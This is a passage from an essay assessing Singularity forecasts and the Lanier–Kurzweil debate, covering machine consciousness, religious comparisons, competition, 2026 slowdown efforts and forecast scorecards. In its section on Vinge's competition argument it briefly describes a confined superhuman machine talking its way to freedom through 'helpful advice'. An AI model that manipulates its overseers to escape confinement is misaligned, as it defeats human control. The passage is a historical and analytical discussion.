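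Kurzweil agreed that no device could detect experience without philosophical assumptions built into it. People's impressions are no better a test. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, the roboticist described a humanoid robot, Cog, that turned its eyes and then its head towards a sound. Very little was going on inside it, yet people felt it had a human presence.

This supports Lanier's doubts about judging other minds, but it doesn't mean that only faith is left. People have reasons for treating a dog differently from a thermostat. A dog has a nervous system much like ours and behaves as we do when it is hurt. Such evidence can make a conclusion about another mind more or less likely without proving it.

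### Kurzweil's neurons and Searle's room

Kurzweil asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside his circle. Computers could already imitate a neuron, or even a substantial cluster of them, in great detail, so he asked where on the "slippery slope" Lanier would stop. The question is harder to avoid if we imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job. Behavior would stay the same throughout, and no single replacement seems important enough to end the person's experience.

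The argument is strong against anyone who claims to know exactly when experience would end. It doesn't prove that experience would survive, because experience might fade gradually while behaviour stayed the same, just as a man can go bald one hair at a time without any single hair making the difference.

Brooks had called Lanier "a closet Searlean", and Kurzweil repeated the charge. The term refers to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined sitting in a locked room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers so good that they think he knows the language, though he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

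He was arguing against the theory that "minds just are computer programs of certain kinds", as a review in The New York Review of Books put it. He thought that brains produce minds through their biology, and that a simulated brain wouldn't think, just as a simulated storm wouldn't make anyone wet. The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if he doesn't.

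Kurzweil complained that Searle and Lanier both assumed their conclusion. This is unfair to Searle, who had an argument, and Lanier had already admitted it. Neither man's view of experience rules out computers surpassing people. Searle's room gives excellent answers, and a machine that worked the same way could design chips and medicines without understanding anything in Searle's sense.

### Darwin as a programmer

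Lanier thought believers needed the fourth belief he attributed to them, that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity, to account for how an intelligent program could arise. If nobody can write one, some other process has to produce it, and natural selection creates clever designs without a designer. Programmers imitate natural selection with genetic algorithms, which make random variations on a program, keep the ones that do best, and then vary those.

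Lanier enjoyed working on such software, but he thought evolution was "brilliant at optimizing, but stupid at strategizing". It improves a design in small steps, each of which has to be useful, and it gets stuck when every small change makes things worse. Suppose an invention needs several mutations, each useless without the others, and each has a one in a million chance of occurring in any one offspring. Two will appear together once in a trillion offspring, and three once in a million trillion. Lanier's example was the wheel, which people invented and evolution apparently never produced. He suspected that human reasoning might do something that Darwin's theory can't explain. More than a decade of research had failed to improve software in general, and Lanier wrote that he wouldn't count on evolution to write code.

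Kurzweil answered that evolution had not missed the wheel entirely. Some proteins form tiny wheel-like structures, larger wheels are of little use without roads, and evolution did produce a species that makes both. The last point shows that a blind process can create something that plans, but it doesn't settle Lanier's question of whether planning is itself Darwinian. The two men largely agreed about software. Kurzweil accepted that simply running a huge genetic algorithm would not produce human-level intelligence.

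Engineers have since mostly managed without Darwinian evolution. Training corrects a neural network's errors directly instead of relying on random mutations. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that sped up part of Gemini's training, does use selection. It keeps the most successful programs and varies them, but a language model proposes the changes, so they are far from random. Lanier thought evolution would need this kind of help to write code.

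### Ability and experience

Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by its intellectual activities, whose results other people can check. Whether a chip design works doesn't depend on whether its designer felt anything. A machine with no conscious experience could therefore meet Good's definition, improve its successors and run factories. Joy's fears don't depend on machines having conscious experience either, since a virus can kill people without feeling anything.

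Uploading is different because it aims to keep a person alive by copying their brain into a computer. Moravec hoped for this. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier vs. Machine Intelligence*, Lanier pointed out that uploading offers an escape from death only to those who believe in machine consciousness. It would work only if the copy were in fact conscious and were the same person.

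The second condition is substantial. Suppose a scanner copies someone's brain without harming it. The copy wakes up in a computer with all the original's memories, while the original is still sitting in the chair. Few people in that chair would agree to die on the grounds that they were already safe in the computer. To agree, they would need to hold something like Lanier's second belief in its strongest form, that a person is a pattern and survives wherever the pattern runs. The copy could answer every question as the original would, but this would show only that it had the same abilities.

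The third belief would make uploading less attractive, since people who thought experience didn't matter would have little reason to want more of it. Kurzweil thought it did matter, and wrote that a world with nobody to experience it "may as well not exist". If machines replace people, as Moravec expected, then by Kurzweil's standard the world would matter only if Searle was wrong to argue that running a program isn't enough to make a machine conscious.

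## The comparison with religious prophecy, and the question of human choice

The hope of surviving death inside a computer sounds religious, and Lanier thought the whole prediction did too. An eschatology, such as the Christian doctrine of the Last Judgment, usually holds that the present world will soon end, that a few people already understand this, that the faithful will escape death, and that history follows a fixed course. People who think the future is settled have little reason to argue about what to build.

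### How well the comparison fits

| Feature | Vinge | Moravec | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end is near | The human era ends soon after superhuman intelligence arrives, probably by 2030 | Computers far surpass people within a few decades | A "rupture" in human history in about 2045 |
| Few people understand | Science fiction writers noticed first | – | Doubters expect steady progress instead of exponential progress |
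| Escape from death | Possible if everything goes well | People copy their minds into machines, which may also revive the dead | "Software-based humans" are immortal |
| History is fixed | The Singularity will happen if it can | Evolution leads to it | The pace is fixed but the outcome is not |

Vinge fits the comparison with religious prophecy worst, because he thought the Singularity might never happen and that life after it could be "pretty bad", with human extinction one of the possibilities. Even immortality troubled him. He wrote that a mind that never grew would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might lose all fellow feeling with the person it had once been.

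None of the three men made survival a reward for belief, and their forecasts contain no judgment of the wicked. Moravec imagined machines reviving the dead in general, and Kurzweil expected the new technologies to become almost free. Geraci and Robinson also report that the scholar Noreen Herzfeld found that such hopes conflict with most of what Christianity promises, although some of the benefits match.

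### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, has made the best-known comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from this world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books about robotics and artificial intelligence.

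*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) gives the passages behind the comparison with religious prophecy. Moravec complained that bodies limit what people can learn, and that death brings a "wanton loss of knowledge and function". The new world in these predictions is cyberspace, where Kurzweil thought a virtual body would "do just fine". Kurzweil also described the work as a spiritual quest and wrote that people need a new religion. Some of the other writers Geraci discusses fit the comparison less well. Kevin Warwick, for example, expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

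These quotations show the resemblance, but Geraci also claims that Jewish and Christian beliefs caused it. His main evidence is a contrast with Japan, where followers of Shinto see sacred power in natural and man-made objects. Shinto priests performed ceremonies when factories installed their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Japanese writers on robots showed less interest in leaving the body behind.

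The contrast suggests that religion affects what people expect from robots. But it can't show that Christianity produced the wish to live for ever, which is much older and more widespread. Chinese alchemists were looking for an elixir of immortality more than two thousand years ago.

Geraci also tried to measure how far these ideas had spread. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 percent had read at least one book of this kind. He recruited them through hobby websites, so they may not be typical. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed the claims.

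Geraci's evidence of political influence is stronger. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology research programme, and Geraci credits him and other advocates with persuading Congress to double spending on it. In 2007 a report by Congress's Joint Economic Committee discussed the Singularity. Kurzweil then helped found Singularity University on a NASA site in California, with money from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 places.

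Engineers were harder to persuade. In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, a magazine with more than 385,000 professional readers, published a special report on the Singularity. Most of the contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal a brain, but almost all thought this was centuries away.

### Proudfoot on software immortality

In a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared the promise of eternal life with the writings of the twelfth-century rabbi Moses Maimonides. Maimonides described a world to come made up of souls without bodies, and said that nobody on earth can understand its bliss. Bostrom similarly imagined a letter from a future being who says that we "cannot fathom" its joy.

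Proudfoot argued that the believers rely on faith at several points, although they say they rely on science:

- Moravec expected future machines to reconstruct people who died long ago from traces left in the solar system. Such traces would fit many different pasts, and he did not explain how the machines would know which one had happened.
- The physicist Frank Tipler thought the machines would revive us out of a sense of obligation to their "ultimate parents". Proudfoot replied that people feel little obligation to other primates, their own closest relatives.
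- Kurzweil conceded that a copy of his mind made during his lifetime would not be him, even if he were then destroyed. He still based his philosophy on the idea that a person is a pattern, which implies that the copy would be him.

These are serious problems for anyone who hopes to live for ever in a computer, but they weaken the prediction much less, because none of its five steps requires anyone to be revived or copied. The books resemble religion most closely in the parts that are least necessary to the prediction. A reader could accept all of Proudfoot's objections and still expect machines to surpass people and take over engineering.

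Proudfoot also used terror management theory to suggest a motive for belief. According to this psychological theory, knowing that we will die causes fear, and believing in immortality helps to control it. That may explain some of Kurzweil's appeal, but it doesn't explain why Joy accepted much of a forecast he dreaded. Critics can have motives too, and Kurzweil thinks people say that death gives life meaning because they need to make death bearable.

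### What the resemblance can show

Proudfoot noted that a resemblance to religion does not make the forecast false. Geraci drew a stronger conclusion in *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), writing that the resemblance calls the forecast into question, since no vision of the apocalypse has yet come true. He granted that a graph of measured progress is more promising than a vision in the night, but he doubted that the email program Kurzweil was then working on at Google, which suggested short replies, was much of a step towards godlike machines. Eight years later, nobody has uploaded a mind, but programs that began by predicting text write most of Anthropic's code, so useful successors to such a program came sooner than his example suggests.

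Thelot (2026) goes further in *The AI Apocalypse*, arguing that the resemblance makes warnings about AI less important for policy. Thelot describes six stages in stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a perfect future. Warnings about superintelligent machines follow the same order, with AI researchers as the rescuers.

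But correct warnings can also follow much of this pattern. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Damage appeared, governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases, and the layer is now recovering. This case fits the pattern except that it doesn't include a perfect future.

Thelot also cites a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the apocalypse. Under Laplace's rule, an event that has failed to happen 200 times in a row has a 1 in 202 chance of happening next time. That is small, but few people would board an aircraft with a 1 in 202 chance of crashing. The list is bound to consist of failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. It also mixes visions with calculations, which deserve different amounts of trust.

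A better test of the inference is whether false forecasts are more likely than true ones to sound religious. They may be, since wishful thinking can produce both errors and promises of paradise. If they are twice as likely to, sounding religious makes a forecast meaningfully less probable but doesn't refute it. Someone who gave this forecast a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) should halve the odds to 1 to 8, which is a chance of 11 percent.

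The prediction's resemblance to religious prophecy may not be evidence against it. Religions have promised what most people want, including health, plenty and long life, so a true forecast of very powerful technology would also sound religious. The Greeks told a myth about men who flew with artificial wings, and people did eventually learn to fly.

The resemblance is more useful for explaining why readers accepted poor evidence. Kurzweil's list of milestones in the history of life was partly guesswork, and his claim of a century of progress in 25 years had no unit of measurement. Readers who hoped to escape death had a reason not to look too closely. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing readers who wanted the forecast to be true with those who did not. It also applies only to how people judged the evidence, and not to the fall in chip prices, which happened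 regardless of what anyone hoped.

### Lanier's later writings

Lanier made the comparison again in his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*, writing that books about the Singularity were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture, the moment when believers rise to heaven, are in evangelical bookstores. In videos from around that time, he claimed that the Singularity was a religion for geeks, and an interviewer on the Singularity Weblog disagreed.

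By then Lanier was less concerned with whether the forecast was true than with how believing it affected people. In an August 2010 New York Times article, which Bard College's Hannah Arendt Center quotes, he complained that talk of artificial intelligence was changing our idea of a person and making people and computers seem like the same kind of thing. He cited the writer Clay Shirky's suggestion that people passing on one another's tweets amounted to thought in a global brain. Lanier thought this gave a machine credit for what people were doing.

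In a 2014 statement for Edge, Lanier added an economic argument. He said that priests have often told people they were serving a god when they were really serving the priests. He saw the same pattern in automatic translation, which depends on huge numbers of examples by human translators. If people believe the translators are helping an artificial mind, they may not notice that the translators are making the owners of the computers rich.

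This argument holds even if the forecast is true. If machines trained on people's work do become more capable than people, that work was worth even more, and it matters more who should be paid for it. Lanier also thought that people who feared the machines, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, were reacting to the same myth as those who welcomed them. But calling both sides believers doesn't show whether the danger is real.

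### Predestination and responsibility

Lanier's most serious charge in 2000 was that the prediction shared "a doctrine of historical predestination" with some of history's worst ideologies. He compared it with Marxism, and thought Marxism's greatest crime was its claim to be the only complete way to understand life. Lanier agreed that technology would soon bring huge and sudden changes, but said that "individual people who do specific things" would be responsible for whatever happened. He called treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", because people stop making choices when they think they have none.

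Kurzweil denied believing in predestination. He saw the coming changes as neither utopian nor dystopian, called technology a double-edged sword, and wrote that no particular story of the 21st century was inevitable. He was certain only that evolution, which for him included technology, would keep accelerating exponentially.

That leaves less room for choice than it seems to, because if nothing can alter the pace, people can steer but not stop or slow down. Kurzweil also called evolution "a spiritual direction" because it leads towards more intelligence, beauty and love, qualities that people have attributed to God in infinite amounts. Someone who believes this has a reason to welcome the acceleration as well as to expect it. When Kurzweil agreed that our destiny is in our hands, he added that "our hands" include our technology, which is the blurring of responsibility that Lanier objected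 to.

Lanier overstated his case when he wrote that there is "no difference" between machine autonomy and people giving up their responsibility. Someone who starts a forest fire is responsible for it, but the fire still spreads by itself, and accepting responsibility won't put it out. In the same way, engineers can be fully to blame for a machine they can no longer control.

Dennett noticed a tension in the essay. In a reply that McCarty quotes, he asked whether Lanier thought the believers were hopelessly wrong, or dangerous because they might succeed. He had seen the same tension in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a 1976 book by Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA. Dennett then suggested a way to combine the two answers, which is that the believers are wrong, but if we take them seriously we will create something else, which is evil.

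This reading fits the essay well. Lanier feared that the believers' ideas would become part of the software that runs society and "cause suffering for millions of people". Software can do that without being intelligent, for example by refusing someone a loan. But the reading depends on the believers being wrong about what machines can do, and they now look much less wrong about software than they did in 2000. As their success becomes more likely, Lanier can rely less on bad software to protect people, and more depends on what people decide to build.

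### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge thought such decisions could not prevent the Singularity. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was terrified of it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. Anyone who refuses an advance therefore loses ground to those who accept it.
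3. A law against it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

He also thought attempts to make the machines safe would fail. Drexler had suggested confining them, or building rules into them, and then examining their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked up by masters who thought a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every half minute that passed outside, and could sooner or later devise "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, so competitors would prefer more dangerous machines.

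Vinge himself wrote that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. If so, the winner of the race gains nothing by owning one, and a competitor who agreed with him would have no reason to build it. Competition could still lead to a superhuman machine, because every machine before it is profitable and nobody knows which one will be superhuman.

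The argument also depends on what the competitors want. Suppose two companies can each race or wait. If each would race even when it knew the other was waiting, promises to wait are useless without enforcement. But if each would rather wait when the other does, they race only because each expects the other to. In that case Lanier is right that belief in an unstoppable technology helps to make it unstoppable, and a trustworthy agreement could change the outcome.

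Scientists have chosen to pause research before. In July 1974 leading American biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers largely observed it until a conference on safety rules at Asilomar, California, the following February. The example contradicts a remark that *Responses to contrarianism in AI* attributes to Kurzweil and dates to January 2020. He compared ethical debates to stones in a stream and said that none had held these technologies up "for one week". But the biologists had much less money at stake than AI companies do, and they stopped for only about seven months.

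AI would be harder to hold back for long. Few companies can now afford to train the strongest models, so those companies are fairly easy to watch. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that this requirement falls about sixfold a year, which would make it 216 times smaller after three years. At an older estimate of threefold a year, it would still be 27 times smaller. A rule that covers a handful of companies today would then have to cover many more. Slower research at the leading companies might slow the improvement in algorithms, though, which would give regulators more time.

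Vinge thought people had some influence over the Singularity. "We are the initiators", he wrote, and he compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can start and perhaps direct. He had hoped that improving human intelligence would be safer than building intelligent machines, but he lost confidence in this because enhancement might create a sinister elite, and because people carry instincts from a long and violent evolutionary past that a newly designed mind might not have.

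### Attempts to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request partly answers Vinge, since an international effort could reach competitors that one country's law would miss. It also shows that many people building these systems do not regard the speed of AI development as fixed.

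Their employers have begun to say similar things. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Supporting a slowdown is easy until somebody has to stop, so these statements are only weak evidence of what the companies would do.

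Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model act as its developers intend). No law required the delay, and he said that no incident had prompted it. On the strictest reading of Vinge, a leading company would not voluntarily give up six weeks.

However, the effect looks very small. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That is about a twentieth of the six weeks, and less than Kurzweil's one week. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, and its decision does not bind anyone else. The estimate comes from a model, so the exact number is uncertain, but it supports Vinge's view that one competitor can do little alone. It does not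 cover a delay by all competitors.

A dispute in the same month was closer to Lanier's concern. On 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both supported keeping people in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

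Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car but less clear for thousands of tasks together. A manager who always follows a program's advice on whom to hire has given up the decision, even if company rules still assign it to her. If rival firms save money the same way, she will find it hard to take the decision back. Power can pass to machines this way without superintelligence, as in Lanier's example of credit ratings, and without anyone choosing it as a policy.

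## How the dated predictions have fared

The forecasters gave rough dates for the arrival of superhuman machines, and some of those dates have passed. Good's was the first, when the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. He had said only that one was more likely than not by then, and a single miss can't refute such a forecast, since someone who gives events a 60 percent chance should expect four in ten not to happen.

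### A scorecard for 2020 and 2026

The table splits the prediction into six claims. The 2020 column shows whether each claim had come true by the date in Lanier's summary. In the 2026 column, "not yet due" means the claim hasn't come true but at least one leading forecaster's deadline hasn't passed. "Partly met" means a substantial part of the claim is true, or the claim is true on one forecaster's figures and false on another's.

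| Claim | End of 2020 | December 2026 | Dates still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer matches the brain | missed | partly met | – |
| Machines beat experts in particular fields | met | met | – |
| Machines match people at all work | missed | not yet due | Kurzweil 2029, Vinge and Joy 2030 |
| Machines lead the design of their successors | missed | partly met | Vinge 2030 |
| General control of matter | missed | not yet due | Drexler 2036 |
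| The end of human dominance | missed | not yet due | Vinge soon after 2030, Kurzweil 2045 |

A thousand dollars now buys as much computing power as Moravec estimated the human brain has, but only about a hundredth of Kurzweil's estimate. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August 2026, always with a person supervising. Chemists can place carbon atoms in pairs, but nobody has built the molecular assembler that Joy expected by about 2020.

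The combined prediction for 2020 therefore failed on five of its six claims, and the sixth had been true of chess since 1997. Lanier's version of the date was clearly wrong, but Kurzweil had never predicted that date.

Vinge's forecast is closer to its deadline, since 22 of the 26 years in his window, 2005 to 2030, have passed. If he had treated every year as equally likely, about 85 percent of the probability would have fallen in those 22 years. But the four remaining years look far more promising than the average year since 2005, so his forecast has a better chance than that calculation implies.

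### Experts, tasks and jobs

The strongest evidence that machines can beat experts comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

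In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

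The top score on the index rose 16-fold in about a year, but the best model still fails on nearly six projects in ten. The index covers only work a freelancer can do on a computer from a written brief. It leaves out nursing, plumbing and running a company, so even a perfect score would not show that machines can do all work.

A computer that does an expert's task well doesn't always replace the expert. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than any radiologist, and that the profession would disappear. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation of why the profession survived. He says hospitals ordered more scans because readings became cheaper, which kept radiologists busy. He also says he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who didn't particularly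 like people and only interpreted scans. According to Hinton, American regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans.

The pattern is similar in the job market so far. HRD America reported in December 2026 that American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs had fallen by 6,000. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is roughly an eighth of one percent of the workforce. The true effect could be smaller, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or larger, because they may quietly stop hiring.

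One of Vinge's lesser-known forecasts has fared poorly. He listed symptoms to expect as the Singularity approached: automation would replace higher and higher levels of work, a shrinking elite would do everything truly productive, and "*true* technological unemployment" would finally arrive. The first symptom has appeared in programming and mathematics, but mass unemployment, for which Vinge gave no date, has not.

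In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the forecast that AI would improve very quickly, which he thinks was clearly right, from the forecast that it would transform the world. He finds the lack of disruption puzzling, though it is less so given that most forecasters had not expected large effects on jobs or national income by now. Todd (2026) makes this point in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and counts himself among those forecasters.

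### Scoring Lanier

Lanier also made forecasts, though he gave few dates. He was right to doubt the prediction for 2020, but he deserves only modest credit because it is usually safe to bet against a dramatic event happening in any particular year.

Lanier did worse on artificial intelligence. He wrote that the whole enterprise rested on "an intellectual mistake" and kept producing badly designed software under new names, first "expert systems" and then "intelligent agents". He meant Turing's assumption that a machine can pass his test only by becoming smarter, and recent Turing tests give Lanier some support. But he also said that AI was better understood as a belief system than as a technology, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is enough to show that he was wrong.

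He predicted a "planet of helpdesks" in which, if Moore's law held for another twenty or thirty years, maintaining all that computation would take up the efforts of almost every living person. That period ends in 2030, and the prediction looks like a miss. Only a few percent of American workers have jobs in computing, and AI now does a growing share of the maintenance. Slower hardware doesn't explain the miss, because the price of computation has kept falling almost as fast as he assumed. He was partly joking, and he also said that this future would bring full employment. Unemployment is low, though few people work on helpdesks.

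Lanier's most important forecast was that computers would not become "superintelligent, virtuoso engineers" if the past fifty years of software were any guide to the next fifty. This was trend extrapolation, the method he criticized in Kurzweil, although Lanier's trend was nearly flat and Kurzweil's was steep. Lanier had reasons for expecting little change, such as the brittleness of software and the burden of old code, but Kurzweil also had reasons for his curves.

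Extrapolating from a flat trend is no safer than extrapolating from a steep one. Mammals stayed small for more than a hundred million years while Lanier's dinosaurs were alive, and a forecast based on that record would have ruled out elephants. Similarly, no one could tell from the software of 1950 to 2000 what would happen once engineers had enough computing power and data to train very large networks.

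Lanier's forecast runs until 2050, so it is not yet due. It also depends on past software being a good guide to the future. If past software turns out to be a bad guide, Lanier can say that his forecast did not fail, but then he predicted very little. Halfway through the period, the trend he relied on has clearly broken.

Lanier's observation that people in AI had begun to treat their work as a craft has held up well. He complained that many of them hoped useful software would evolve and didn't much care how it worked. He thought this attitude was intellectually lazy, though he admitted that craft traditions can produce plenty of useful technology. AI has since done so, and engineers still can't fully explain what happens inside a large neural network.

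His only confident forecast of success for a machine, that a program would win the Loebner contest's cash prize, failed.

### How independent judges scored Kurzweil

Kurzweil put far more claims on record than Lanier, enough to count his hits and misses. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) took 172 statements about 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through another website, also judged them.

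A later project used 34 volunteers to assess 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12 percent were rated true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

| Judges | Year of the forecasts | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 94% | – | 6% |
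| First volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Later volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 forecasts as correct. Even the more generous of the two volunteer groups gave him less than half that success rate. The score also depends on who is judging, since the two groups differed by 12 percentage points on the same statements.

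These scores are lower than Kurzweil claimed, but Armstrong still called him an acceptable forecaster, though one with very poor self-assessment. Many of the statements were specific enough that guessing would have done worse. Nobody scored a comparable set of forecasts made by other people in 1999, so we can't tell how he compares with his rivals.

A commenter on Armstrong's post thought Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. By 2019, people could use translation apps in conversation and neural networks were in wide use, but computer chips made of carbon nanotubes had not arrived. Several of his worst misses concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images good enough to make the caller seem present. If the commenter is right, Kurzweil was most reliable on software, the subject on which Lanier thought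 the forecasters were weakest.

Some of Kurzweil's admirers think he was right about everything except the timing. Judges could test this by scoring his predictions for 2019 again in 2029, but they would have to allow for a bias in his favour. Most of the predictions describe inventions, which rarely disappear once they exist, so his score will tend to rise with time regardless of how good his method was.

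### Vague wording and selective memory

A single word in a forecast can change how judges mark it. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told its judges, as an example, to mark a forecast of a major pandemic "in 2018" false or weakly false, but to mark it true or weakly true if the wording was "around 2018". Lanier's sentence contains both "maybe" and "about". With five years' leeway after 2020, its deadline passed at the end of 2025, but the wording doesn't settle how much leeway is fair.

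Totals also depend on how the judge divides a text into forecasts. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's project counted these as two forecasts, so Kurzweil got a miss for the first and a hit for the second, although the second was hardly a prediction. Splitting a text can also lower the score. If four statements depend on one invention that nobody makes, a strict judge counts four misses, while Kurzweil might count one.

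The Riemann proof shows how much wording matters even when everyone agrees about what happened. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions with a million-dollar reward for each. Before 2026, three groups of people had estimated when AI would solve one:

- In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind, according to Todd.
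- Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked 339 experts whether AI would solve such a problem or "substantially assist" by 2040. The median answer was a 60 percent chance.
- Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) asks when an AI "operating independently" will solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035.

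The panel's question was clearly answered fourteen years early. The Metaculus question remains open because Alpöge guided Claude and the question requires publication in a journal. Someone could therefore cite the same proof as a success for machines or say that the predicted event has not happened yet.

Experts who read the same wording also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the panel put the chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040 at 81 percent, while another quarter put it at 30 percent.

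People also distort the record by retelling the forecasts that make a good story. One of Kurzweil's defenders recalls his 1980s prediction that a computer would beat the best chess players by 1998, which Deep Blue did in 1997, while his critics recall his predictions about virtual reality. A clip of Hinton admitting his mistake about radiologists spread widely in September 2026, but few people would share a clip of a forecaster who had been roughly right.

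Successful predictions call for the same caution. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the recent progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt may have understood something that others missed, or he may have been lucky. If an event will happen within the next century and a hundred people each guess a different year, one of them will be right by chance.

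### How good forecasts of AI have been

A fair assessment has to include everybody's forecasts, not just the memorable ones. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found that experts contradicted one another, and that both experts and amateurs most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. Such a date is convenient for forecasters because it makes the subject urgent, but nobody can check it for many years. Lanier's summary, which gives twenty years, fits this pattern better than the forecasts of Kurzweil and Joy, who looked about thirty years ahead.

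Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion was that experts' predictions could not be told apart from those of amateurs. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) showed that this came from a spreadsheet mistake, and both authors agreed. AI Impacts, the group she founded, then removed entries from the collection that were not really about general AI and added some that were missing, which left 65 predictions according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The average date moved from 2040 to 2046.

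In the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie asked 63 of his colleagues when they expected machines to reach human intelligence. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found that their answers were not much more optimistic than those in modern surveys, and were more cautious than the six early public statements in its collection. The comparison is rough because Michie offered no choice between twenty and fifty years. But it suggests that people who volunteer a date, as Good, Vinge and Kurzweil did, tend to be more hopeful than people who are asked for one.

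Short-range forecasts have done fairly well, though forecasting even one year ahead is evidently still difficult. In 2016, researchers estimated when AI would reach various milestones, such as winning at poker. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later found that their estimates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, mostly by small margins. The State of AI Report, an annual review that makes and grades its own forecasts for the year ahead, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69.

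Since 2025, most of the errors have been in the same direction. Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
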